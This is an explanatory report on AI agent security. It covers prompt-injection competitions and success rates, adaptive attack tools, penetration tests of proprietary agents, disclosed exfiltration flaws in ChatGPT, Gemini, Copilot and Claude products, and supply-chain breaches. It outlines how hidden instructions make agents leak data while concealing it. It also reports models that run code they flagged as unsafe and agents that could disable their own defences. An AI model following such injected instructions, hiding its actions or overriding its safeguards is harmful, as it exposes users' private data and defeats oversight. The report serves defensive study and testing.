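AgentDojo's standard attacks were written in advance, whereas competitions pay people to invent new ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a large competition that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Participants tried to make 22 models commit many kinds of policy violations. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded.

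The competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 tested only indirect prompt injection. It ran for three weeks with a prize pool of $40,000. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with business or household tools, 15 coding agents, and eight agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. Gray Swan designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers, some of whose staff co-wrote the paper. Participants saw the models under random names, which made it harder to favour or avoid a particular company.

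An attack also had to stay hidden from the user. In most scenarios, a program first checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. A language model then graded the agent's final reply on up to three criteria, always including whether the reply concealed the attack. The reasoning is that people mostly read the final reply. Products often keep a record of every tool call, but few users would read it, so someone who sees a normal summary of their inbox has no reason to suspect an attack.

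Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents with tools were the easiest to attack, with an average rate of 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for screen-operating agents and 2.5% for coding agents. Individual models differed widely from these averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were both weaker on screen tasks than with tools, with rates of 16.2% and 8.9% for Gemini and 1.1% and 0.6% for Claude.

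Models' capability explained little of the difference in their attack success rates. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2, although the two had similar science scores. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more. A buyer therefore can't infer resistance to attack from general benchmark results.

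The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and decide whether to submit it for judging. The researchers divided successes by all tries, which gives an overall rate of about 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%. A reader who compares two tests therefore has to check that both count attempts the same way.

### Harsher and milder than real life

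Participants saw the whole conversation that led up to the attack, knew the exact tool call they had to cause, and could watch which tools the agent had used. A stranger who emails a company would usually have to find all this out first. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off, to make the comparison fair to models without one. In a later test, Kimi K2 resisted attacks slightly better with reasoning on, so some of the attack success rates may be higher than they would be in a product.

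Other conditions made the test milder. Attackers controlled only a fixed part of one document and had one turn, so they couldn't build trust over several emails or combine two messages. The prize money was small compared with what a successful payment fraud could bring in. An attack that worked but left a trace in the agent's reply counted as a failure.

The concealment rule matters a good deal to a business, because if the forbidden action is a bank transfer, the company has lost the money whether or not the agent mentions it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the forbidden action in about 16% of attempts and satisfied the concealment grader in roughly half of those cases. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That is fair given what the attackers knew, but the rates are too low as a measure of all harm because they leave out harmful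 actions that the agent didn't conceal.

They also warn against treating the rates as a measure of security in real deployments, because participants spread their effort unevenly and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since it stayed largely stable throughout the competition and most models faced a similar number of attackers.

### What repetition does to a small rate

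A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. At 8.5%, the chance is about 59% after only ten attempts.

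Real attempts are not independent, though, partly because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks on an agent succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of twenty and never in the other nineteen. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but 100 attempts at every scenario would break about 5% of the scenarios rather than 39%, because more attempts don't help in the other nineteen. Something like this happened to Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition. It faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or about 320 per scenario. The formula predicts that participants would break about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 13 of the 37, or 35%. The comparison is rough, since participants did not divide their attempts evenly.

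Attackers also learn from each failure what to change, which has the opposite effect. The fiftieth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. *BrowseSafe++* shows both effects because it reports the success rate of an original attack and the rate after up to 64 tries with revisions. The third column below applies the formula to the first-try rate.

| Target | First try | Formula, 64 tries | Measured, up to 64 tries |
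|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |

The formula's estimate is far too high for Sonnet 5 and far too low for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 looks four times as resistant as Sonnet 5 on the first try, but it is about half as resistant after 64 tries.

Developers sometimes publish measured success rates for repeated attacks, which are more useful than calculated ones. VentureBeat reported several from the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6%, or 57.1% with the safeguards on. If the attempts had been independent, the chance without safeguards would have reached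 79% by the eighth. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded. A single rate for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore of little use without the type of work and the number of attempts.

The formula should use the number of attacks, which is much smaller than the number of emails an agent reads. A company can also limit the number of attacks, for example by capping runs per hour, as the support agent's cap does.

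### Adaptive attacks and why fixed tests go stale

In a static attack, the tester plants a prewritten text once. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target. He et al. point out that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses: the attacker knows what defence is in place and plans around it, or the attacker tries an attack, watches the result and revises. In the strongest tests, the attacker does both.

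Software can revise the attacks. In a common method, one language model writes several versions of an attack, and the tester runs each against the agent. A second model scores how close the agent came to taking the forbidden action in each run. The first model then rewrites the highest-scoring versions, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of runs per task.

This gives the attacker a view of the agent's behaviour that an outsider would rarely have, since someone who emails a company sees at most the reply. But many agent products are sold to the public, so an attacker can buy a subscription and practise in private. An attacker can even practise on a different model, since some attacks work on more than one. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each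 of the others. Attacks transferred poorly in the other direction, and none that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks succeeded against all seven targets on 28% of the tasks, though the attacker had worked on each target separately.

Fixed tests lose their value as developers train their models to resist the attacks in them. On Reflection's version of AgentDojo, five of the eleven models tested had attack success rates below 1%. Reflection then added a short paragraph to the harness's instructions, telling the agent to treat tool results as data and ignore any orders in them. With it, nine of the eleven had rates below 1%, and Inkling 1T's rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1%. An attacker who knew about the paragraph would write a different message, and Reflection acknowledges that its figures measure resistance to one fixed attack.

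Even the models with no recorded failures may sometimes fail. Each model was attacked in 949 runs, and if those runs were independent, a model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would have about a one in twenty chance of showing no failures.

Reflection also had Gray Swan attack Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts rarely worked, but Reflection reports that a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios across several test areas, including prompt injection. On the fixed test, Beam's rate was 3.1% without the extra paragraph and 0.3% with it. Gray Swan had trained the injection attacker against Claude models, so its results can't be used to compare developers fairly.

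The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reaches the same conclusion in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. It argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers do, and it values competitions for that reason. An earlier CAISI post listed adaptive testing among its main recommendations. Researchers outside the large laboratories have started to work this way too. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), published in October, describes a method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that combines adaptive attacks with testing one variable at a time.

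Fixed tests are still useful for finding products that are plainly not ready. If an agent follows an attack that has been public for two years, a buyer doesn't need a harder test to rule it out. Passing a fixed test shows only that the agent resists old attacks.

### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Vendors that use automated attackers can collect thousands of successful attacks. In one study, He and colleagues tested whether a large number of successful attacks means the testing was thorough. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

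The researchers then used reinforcement learning to retrain the model on each collection, and attacked the two retrained models with three methods that neither tool had used. In the worst case, the model trained on the larger collection failed on 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on the smaller one. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four combinations of model and training method they tried.

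Their explanation is that an attack tool earns a reward for every success, so once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it keeps using it. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack worked and compiled the techniques into a dictionary. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary accounted for attacks from another source. If a tool kept finding new techniques, its score should have risen as its collection grew. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. The researchers' own tool, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique, later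 reached about 0.6. Models trained on its attacks failed on at most 10% of tasks against attackers that kept revising their attacks, and the retrained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original.

The experiment used only 40 tasks, so the difference between 47.5% and 27.5% is 19 tasks against 11. According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The models are also far smaller than those in commercial agents, and developers with more resources may get more variety from their tools.

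Other collections show similar repetition. In the Gray Swan competition, one participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models. The organisers had removed only exact duplicates, so the total of 8,648 successful attacks includes many near-duplicates. *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, by the cloud company Lambda, groups 1,433 winning attacks from Lambda's own competition and reports the same techniques in unrelated lines of business. For example, a false claim of a manager's approval got past an expenses agent, and essentially the same claim worked on an agent that reorders industrial supplies. This suggests that a company with several agents should try each technique on all of them, instead of writing a separate list of attacks for each department.

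### Newer models and developers' own scores

The models in the March 2026 paper date from 2025, and their successors are considerably harder to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model a defence rate of 99.79% against indirect injection, up from 96.23%, which means attacks succeed about one eighteenth as often. OpenAI also retired two older injection tests, one of them for connectors, because recent models were scoring near the maximum on them.

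That is a large gain, but the internal test uses GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, which OpenAI also uses to train its models. Attackers using other methods might succeed more often. OpenAI also had Gray Swan test the model, which partly addresses this concern. Even at a 0.21% success rate per attempt, the formula gives a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, subject to the uncertainty already described. The score applies only to GPT-6 Astra, so the later GPT-6.2 Astra needs separate testing.

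System cards also report on direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Astra scores 99.99% on these. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for the earlier GPT-5.6, with low failure rates in direct chat and higher ones when the attack arrives through tools. The rate for attacks through tools is the relevant one for an agent with a mailbox.

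Anthropic's cards also point to steady improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's external injection benchmark. The marketing firm Digital Applied (2026) cites that card's figure of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding work, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. In July, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5's largest agent-safety gain over Opus 4.8 was in injection resistance, with improvements in coding, screen and browser work.

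Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The remark concerns safety tests in general. In an injection test, a model might recognise that a mailbox is artificial and be more careful there than in a real one, and a low score would not rule this out.

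Gray Swan has continued the competition. Reflection lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, with scenarios about irreversible harm, such as leaked data and unintended payments. These rounds test newer models against newly invented attacks, so their results should count for more than a score from the 2025 models or from a fixed benchmark.

Most of these tests attack a model in a harness built for testing, and the effect of Reflection's one paragraph shows how much a harness can change the result. A three-week public bounty described in Reflection's report tests something closer to what a company would buy, because participants attack production agent harnesses. Gray Swan runs the bounty, and Reflection and other developers sponsor it. Reflection, as a sponsor, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. A product's own filters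 and permission checks can stop an attack that the model would have followed, so a successful attack in the bounty is evidence of a weakness in the whole product.

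## Penetration tests and disclosed flaws in real products

An agent product includes a model, tools, the servers that host it and the logs used to detect intruders. In a penetration test, people attack the whole product with the owner's permission, looking for one way to cause harm. A benchmark instead produces a rate that people can compare across models.

A penetration test produces a list of weaknesses, usually with a demonstration of each. A successful attack proves that the harm was possible in that version of the product. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the product is secure, because the testers may have missed something or run out of time.

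### IBM's two tests

Most research on agent weaknesses covers open-source software, because anyone can read the code. Companies that sell agents tend to have stricter coding standards and security reviews, so their products might be safer. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests that IBM Research ran in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agents.

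The first product was an assistant that diagnoses and fixes bugs in code stored on GitHub, a site where developers keep and discuss their projects. People report bugs there in posts called issues. When a developer adds a special tag to an issue, the assistant copies the project's code, reads the issue and its comments, and posts a diagnosis. It can also propose a change to the code, which a developer then reviews.

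The weaker of two assumed attackers could read the code and file issues, as almost anyone can on a public project, but could not change anything. This attacker had to wait for the owner to tag the issue. The stronger attacker could also change the code in one repository and wanted to reach other repositories or the servers.

The assistant compared the error reports in an issue with the actual code, and when the two disagreed, it often treated the issue as correct. Even the weaker attacker could therefore invent an error and get the assistant to edit its own copy of the code to match, which distorted the fix it recommended. A developer still had to accept that fix before it affected the project.

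In the attack on the servers, instructions hidden in an issue led the assistant to misuse its terminal tool and run the testers' code. No one had to accept a fix for this to work. The testers then opened a connection to a server outside the company and reached cloud storage that held copies of other repositories. So a stranger who could only report a bug in one project might have been able to read another project's private code.

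The testers had the product's source code and a diagram of its infrastructure. They say this only saved time, since a determined outsider could have worked out much of the same information. The assistant posted detailed replies even when an injection failed, and attackers could practise on repositories of their own.

The second product let users build chatbot agents from a library of tools and publish them at a web address. The testers assumed the attacker was an ordinary user with a valid account. Running code was part of the service, so they examined whether that code could reach anything beyond the user's own agent.

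The code ran in a container that could connect to any outside address. The container also held security certificates and the addresses of internal services, and some of its storage persisted between sessions, so one user might have found files another had left. When the testers asked the agent for code that would open a connection to an outside server, the model flagged the code as possibly unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging screen for custom tools ran code without involving the model, so making the model more resistant to injection would not have prevented this, and testing attacks on the model alone would not have revealed it.

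These results show that a proprietary product cannot be assumed safe, but two products are too few to estimate how many commercial agents have similar weaknesses. The IBM team tests products regularly and may also have chosen these two because they had interesting faults. Both development teams received the findings and may have repaired their products since.

### Why three defences failed

After the tests, Eykholt and colleagues asked the developers what protections they had relied on. The team behind the GitHub assistant relied on user approval, reasoning that a developer who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub shows the developer a formatted version of the issue, while the assistant reads the raw text, so an attacker can hide instructions that the developer approves without seeing.

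Approval fatigue was not the cause here, because even an alert developer with one issue to review each day would have missed the hidden text. The tag also came too early, before the assistant had chosen any action that the developer could refuse.

The assistant's second defence was a list of permitted terminal commands and a list of forbidden ones. The developers chose the permitted commands from those the assistant often used in benchmark runs. Some of these have little-known features that can start other programs, and an attacker could also attach a forbidden command to a permitted one.

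This list was a fixed check outside the model, but it failed because it checked how a command was worded rather than what the command did. An operating system restriction on which files and networks the agent can reach would have applied however the attacker phrased the command.

The developers also trusted their cloud environment, which had hosted ordinary applications and already had logging and monitoring. The monitoring did not flag the attacks because they came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address. The logs also did not always record the agent's steps, so staff would have struggled to work out why it had misbehaved.

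Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted, limiting its outbound connections to named destinations and granting access according to the current task. They also recommend checking the agent's inputs and outputs and logging its steps. They doubt that most developers know enough to build this themselves, and call on researchers to supply ready-made sandboxes.

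### OpenClaw's layered defences

To see whether agent security had improved since 2025, the same researchers reviewed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can run commands, operate a browser and change files on the user's computer. The researchers chose it partly because companies often copy or borrow from projects like it. The review covers the code and design as of February 2026, and the researchers did not carry out most of the possible attacks it describes.

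OpenClaw had more protection than either of the products from 2025. It uses lists to control who may message the agent and which tools the agent may use. Tools can run in containers, a scanner checks add-on skills for malicious code, and an audit program looks for risky settings. The project also listed formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) for several components, but its developers have removed the repository with that work, so outsiders cannot check it.

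The lists are difficult to use correctly. Rules can apply to the whole system, one agent, one session or one tool, and complicated priorities determine which rule takes effect. A user can easily write a valid rule that allows more than they intended. The audit program may not catch the mistake, because it can only check the rule itself, not what the user meant it to do.

The more serious problem is that OpenClaw's main session runs outside the sandbox by default and usually has all the permissions of the person who installed it, so it can edit its own settings and code. In theory, a hidden instruction in a file or web page could make the agent switch off its other defences. Eykholt and colleagues regard this as a consequence of letting an agent act as the user, which patching a single bug would not fix. A company can avoid it by running the agent under a separate account that cannot change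 the agent's configuration.

### Five flaws that researchers disclosed

Researchers also test products without being hired to. They normally report a flaw to the vendor privately and publish it after the vendor fixes it or a deadline passes. Most of the researchers discussed here work for security companies, which benefit from alarming results, but a vendor's fix is good evidence that a flaw was real.

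Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT's connections to apps such as Gmail. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions and waits for the user to ask ChatGPT for help with the mailbox. ChatGPT then sends out private data while giving the user an ordinary answer. In another version, a shared file plants a rule in ChatGPT's long-term memory that makes it follow the attacker's instructions in later conversations. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI normally kept memory and connected apps from working in the same chat, but the planted rule got around this.

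Google's Gemini assistant had a similar weakness in its link to Google Calendar, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. Researchers at the security company Miggo put instructions in the description of a meeting invitation. When the user later asked about their schedule, Gemini followed the instructions and summarised the user's private meetings in a new calendar event. The Hacker News reports that in many company calendars the attacker could read that event. Each step was something a user might request, so a filter for suspicious wording would have had little to detect.

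The newest case concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mail and documents. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), a disclosure from the network security company Cato, describes three ways an email could make Copilot leak data. The same research team found a comparable flaw, EchoLeak, in 2025. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot refused a direct instruction in an email but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement.

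In April 2026, LayerX, a browser security company, reported that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension that acts on web pages, accepted commands from any script running on the Claude website, including scripts from other extensions. Anthropic then restricted outside callers to nine fixed tasks. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that another company, Manifold Security, could still start those tasks with a forged mouse click. Three of the tasks read the user's mail, latest document or calendar. By default the user must still approve the task, but it runs silently if the user has chosen "Act without asking".

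The fifth case involves coding agents that respond automatically to proposed code changes. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents from three vendors on the vendors' own repositories, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). Anthropic's agent disclosed secrets. Google's failed to enforce a restriction the operator had set. OpenAI's had a weakness in multi-stage workflows, where a later stage could trust material left by an earlier one.

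| Product | Entry point | What the flaw exposed | Vendor's response and time to a fix | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with connected apps | Email or shared file | Mailbox, contacts and long-term memory | OpenAI fixed it in 11 to 15 weeks | Radware had seen none |
| Gemini with Calendar | Meeting invitation | Private meetings; creation of new events | Google confirmed and fixed it; time unknown | No known reports |
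| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Mail, documents and other data open to the employee | Microsoft fixed one flaw in 4 to 7 weeks and two in 12 to 16 weeks | Cato knew of none |
| Claude for Chrome (forged click) | Another browser extension | Gmail, latest Google document and calendar | Anthropic closed the report; no fix after nearly 8 weeks | No known reports |
| Claude Code's GitHub workflow | Proposed code change | Secrets available to the workflow | Anthropic patched several findings and paid for them; times unknown | No known reports |

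The ranges for ChatGPT and Copilot are given because it is uncertain exactly when the researchers reported each flaw. Security Boulevard's *Radware Discloses ZombieAgent Technique to Compromise AI Agents* (2026) reports that Radware had seen no real attacks. For Copilot, Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that the researchers disclosed the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the three repair dates, the last of which was 15 November.

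### How long fixes take

Other cases widen the range of repair times. OpenAI took 15 days in April 2025 to fix a flaw that let a crafted link submit instructions to ChatGPT, according to the timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*. Microsoft received a report of a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot in December 2025 and released the patch on 18 August 2026, according to the United Nations University (UNU).

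SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports that Rein Security told a large retailer in March 2026 that outsiders could run code behind its shopping assistant. Rein says the retailer had not fixed the flaws 125 days later. Rein did not name the retailer, so the case relies on Rein's account.

The Claude for Chrome case has better evidence because The Hacker News itself unpacked the extension and checked the code. Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's two reports within a day and then closed both. It said an earlier report already covered the forged click. The second issue was a way to start the extension with permission checks off, which Anthropic said arose only in tasks the user had chosen to run unattended. Anthropic marked its internal record for the earlier report as resolved before 9 June, but the code was unchanged in the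 version released on 7 July.

Vendors also disagree with researchers about what needs fixing. At a security conference in August 2026, the company Zenity presented attacks on five browser agents. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, only Google patched everything Zenity reported. The other vendors said they could not reproduce some flaws, did not think them worth fixing, or already knew about them. An average fix time would leave out every flaw a vendor had decided not to fix, which would make vendors look faster than they are.

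Most of these fixes take place on the vendor's servers, so customers don't have to install anything but also can't inspect the repair. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that Radware said when OpenAI fixed the flaw but not how. Without that explanation, customers cannot judge whether the vendor removed the underlying weakness or only blocked one version of the attack.

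Researchers have repeatedly got past earlier fixes. Before ZombieAgent, Radware had found a ChatGPT flaw called ShadowLeak, which OpenAI repaired within 11 weeks, by Radware's timeline. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web links to carry data out, so ZombieAgent used links that the attacker had prepared in advance. After EchoLeak, Microsoft restricted which images a browser could load, but one of the three newer attacks sent its request through a Microsoft service. Anthropic first repaired the browser extension nine days after LayerX's report, and LayerX got around that repair.

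Meged had the same experience with Anthropic's coding agent. He says each patch closed the specific hole but also showed him where to look next. He argues that paying for one bug at a time lets a vendor treat a shared design fault as a series of separate, closed cases, though he does not call the patches careless. A quick fix is therefore good news about one flaw but only weak evidence that the product will resist the next variation.

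### Software errors and model errors

Some of the flaws were ordinary programming mistakes. The forged click worked because Anthropic's extension did not check whether a person had made it, and it worked with every Claude model Manifold tried. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports similar weaknesses that could let malicious extensions manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude's extension.

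The Gemini flaw came mainly from the model, which treated text in an invitation as a request from the user. Google's calendar worked as designed and created the requested event.

Most of the other attacks needed both kinds of failure. In the Copilot case, the model followed instructions in an email, and then ordinary software let the data out through three routes. One used an image address that Microsoft's search engine fetched. Another used a link inside a generated document, which a background service opened. The third went through Copilot's code sandbox, which Microsoft had meant to isolate from the network. Blocking all three routes would stop these leaks even if Copilot followed the email's instructions.

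Another Copilot attack, ChatMate, combined the two in a similar way. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* reports that the security company Rubrik directed Copilot with hidden text in a document, then escaped Copilot's sandbox through a path traversal error, in which software accepts a file location outside the permitted area. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine running it did. Rubrik reported the error in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in April and paid $48,000.

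Meged describes injection as only the delivery mechanism in his tests. The harness approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output by default. Each decision was reasonable alone, but together they disclosed a secret. The IBM tests found a similar combination of a manipulated model, a weak command list and a poorly isolated server.

Vendors can fully fix ordinary bugs, but training can only make a model's mistakes rarer. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) adds that no patch changes an agent's authority while it works. A browser agent with every known bug fixed can still read whatever the employee is logged in to.

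### Why counts of flaws mislead

Copilot appears more often than any other product in these disclosures. Besides the flaws already described, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* covers one from June 2026, and Microsoft published three more in May. Vendors differ in what they disclose, so this does not make Copilot the least secure product. According to Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026), Microsoft published the three May flaws under a policy of disclosing flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to act. By contrast, The Hacker News found no public advisory from Anthropic about the forged click.

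Researchers also tend to examine well-known products, where a finding attracts more attention, and they return to products they have already broken, as Cato's and Radware's teams did. A less popular agent may have no disclosed flaws because nobody has tested it.

The lack of reported attacks using these flaws is also weak evidence of safety. Attackers have harmed real users of other agents, and a customer would probably never notice a theft through ChatGPT. Radware points out that ChatGPT acts from OpenAI's own servers, so a theft leaves no trace on the employee's computer or the company's network. The vendor could search its own records, and UNU reports that Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited the consumer Copilot flaw before the patch.

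## Risks from connectors, packages and model suppliers

A vendor can fix flaws in its own product, but the product also relies on models, software and accounts that other organisations control. A problem with any of these can affect a company even if it has configured its agent correctly.

| Dependency | Compromise | Silent change | Outage or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | An intruder reads the business data in each request or alters the replies that steer the agent | The agent chooses different tools or words its output differently | Work stops, perhaps halfway through a task |
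| Open-source packages | Malicious code runs with the agent's access and copies its credentials | A function drops or alters data without an error | New installations fail, while running copies usually carry on |
| MCP servers | The server misuses credentials it holds or returns hidden instructions | A tool does something new under its old name | The agent loses the tool and may try another route |
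| Add-on skills | The agent follows hostile instructions as part of its job | A revised instruction file changes how the agent works | Installed copies keep working but get no more fixes |
| Stored access tokens | A thief enters the connected service as the agent | A token gains or loses scope | The service refuses the agent's requests |
| Connected services | False records mislead the agent | A renamed field makes entries wrong or incomplete | The agent fails or works from old data |

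When a vendor hosts the agent, customers usually can't see its packages or its token store, so they rely on the vendor to notice a problem and tell them.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that sends an agent's requests to models from different suppliers and records what the requests cost. Users install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index that distributes most Python packages.

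The attack started in a different product, a security scanner called Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains how they believe it spread. LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes new releases, did not specify which version of Trivy to run, so it ran a compromised one. All stages of the build shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, so the scanner could read those credentials even though it didn't need them.

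On 24 March 2026, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They did not change the main source code on GitHub, so a customer who reviewed it would not have found the malicious code. In the first version, that code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. The second version added a file that Python runs every time it starts, including during installation. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a server LiteLLM did not own. On a machine that runs a business agent, those secrets could give the attackers access to many of the systems the agent works with.

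FutureSearch, a company that sells research agents, was the first to report the malware to PyPI. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that an MCP plugin in a code editor had installed LiteLLM because another package required it. The malware might have gone unnoticed for longer if a bug had not made it start copies of itself until the computer crashed.

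Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while PyPI reports two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more convincing because PyPI quarantined the packages itself and received the first report 79 minutes after the upload, when the packages were already gone according to the other two accounts. Download counts overstate the number of victims because an automated build system may download the same package many times.

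PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image specified exact versions. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have allowed a malicious version. A company could therefore have received the malware through an agent framework without choosing to install LiteLLM.

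### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift stored an OAuth token for each connection. OAuth is a standard that lets one service act in another without the user's password.

Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code, according to an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, summarised in Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and stole customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August the intruder used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce systems and searched it for passwords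 and cloud keys. The intruder also read email in a very small number of Google accounts connected to Drift. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations might be affected (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*).

The internet services company Cloudflare (2025), which had used Drift to let website visitors contact it, published a timeline of the attack on its records. The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August, then counted records and checked how many requests the system would allow. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job to hide the theft. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not hear that it was affected until 23 August.

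Cloudflare found 104 Cloudflare access tokens in the stolen text, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. The theft still exposed its customers' secrets, and those customers had no reason to know that Cloudflare's Drift connection could reach those secrets.

The thief never needed to deceive the chat agent, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the theft. Limits in Salesforce could have helped. A website chat tool may need permission to create contacts, but it rarely needs to read every support case. Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes from a fixed list of IP addresses, and the thief used others. Cloudflare now recommends accepting such tokens only from expected addresses. This would have blocked the logins Cloudflare recorded, though an intruder inside Drift's cloud might have managed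 to send requests from an approved address.

### Flaws in MCP servers

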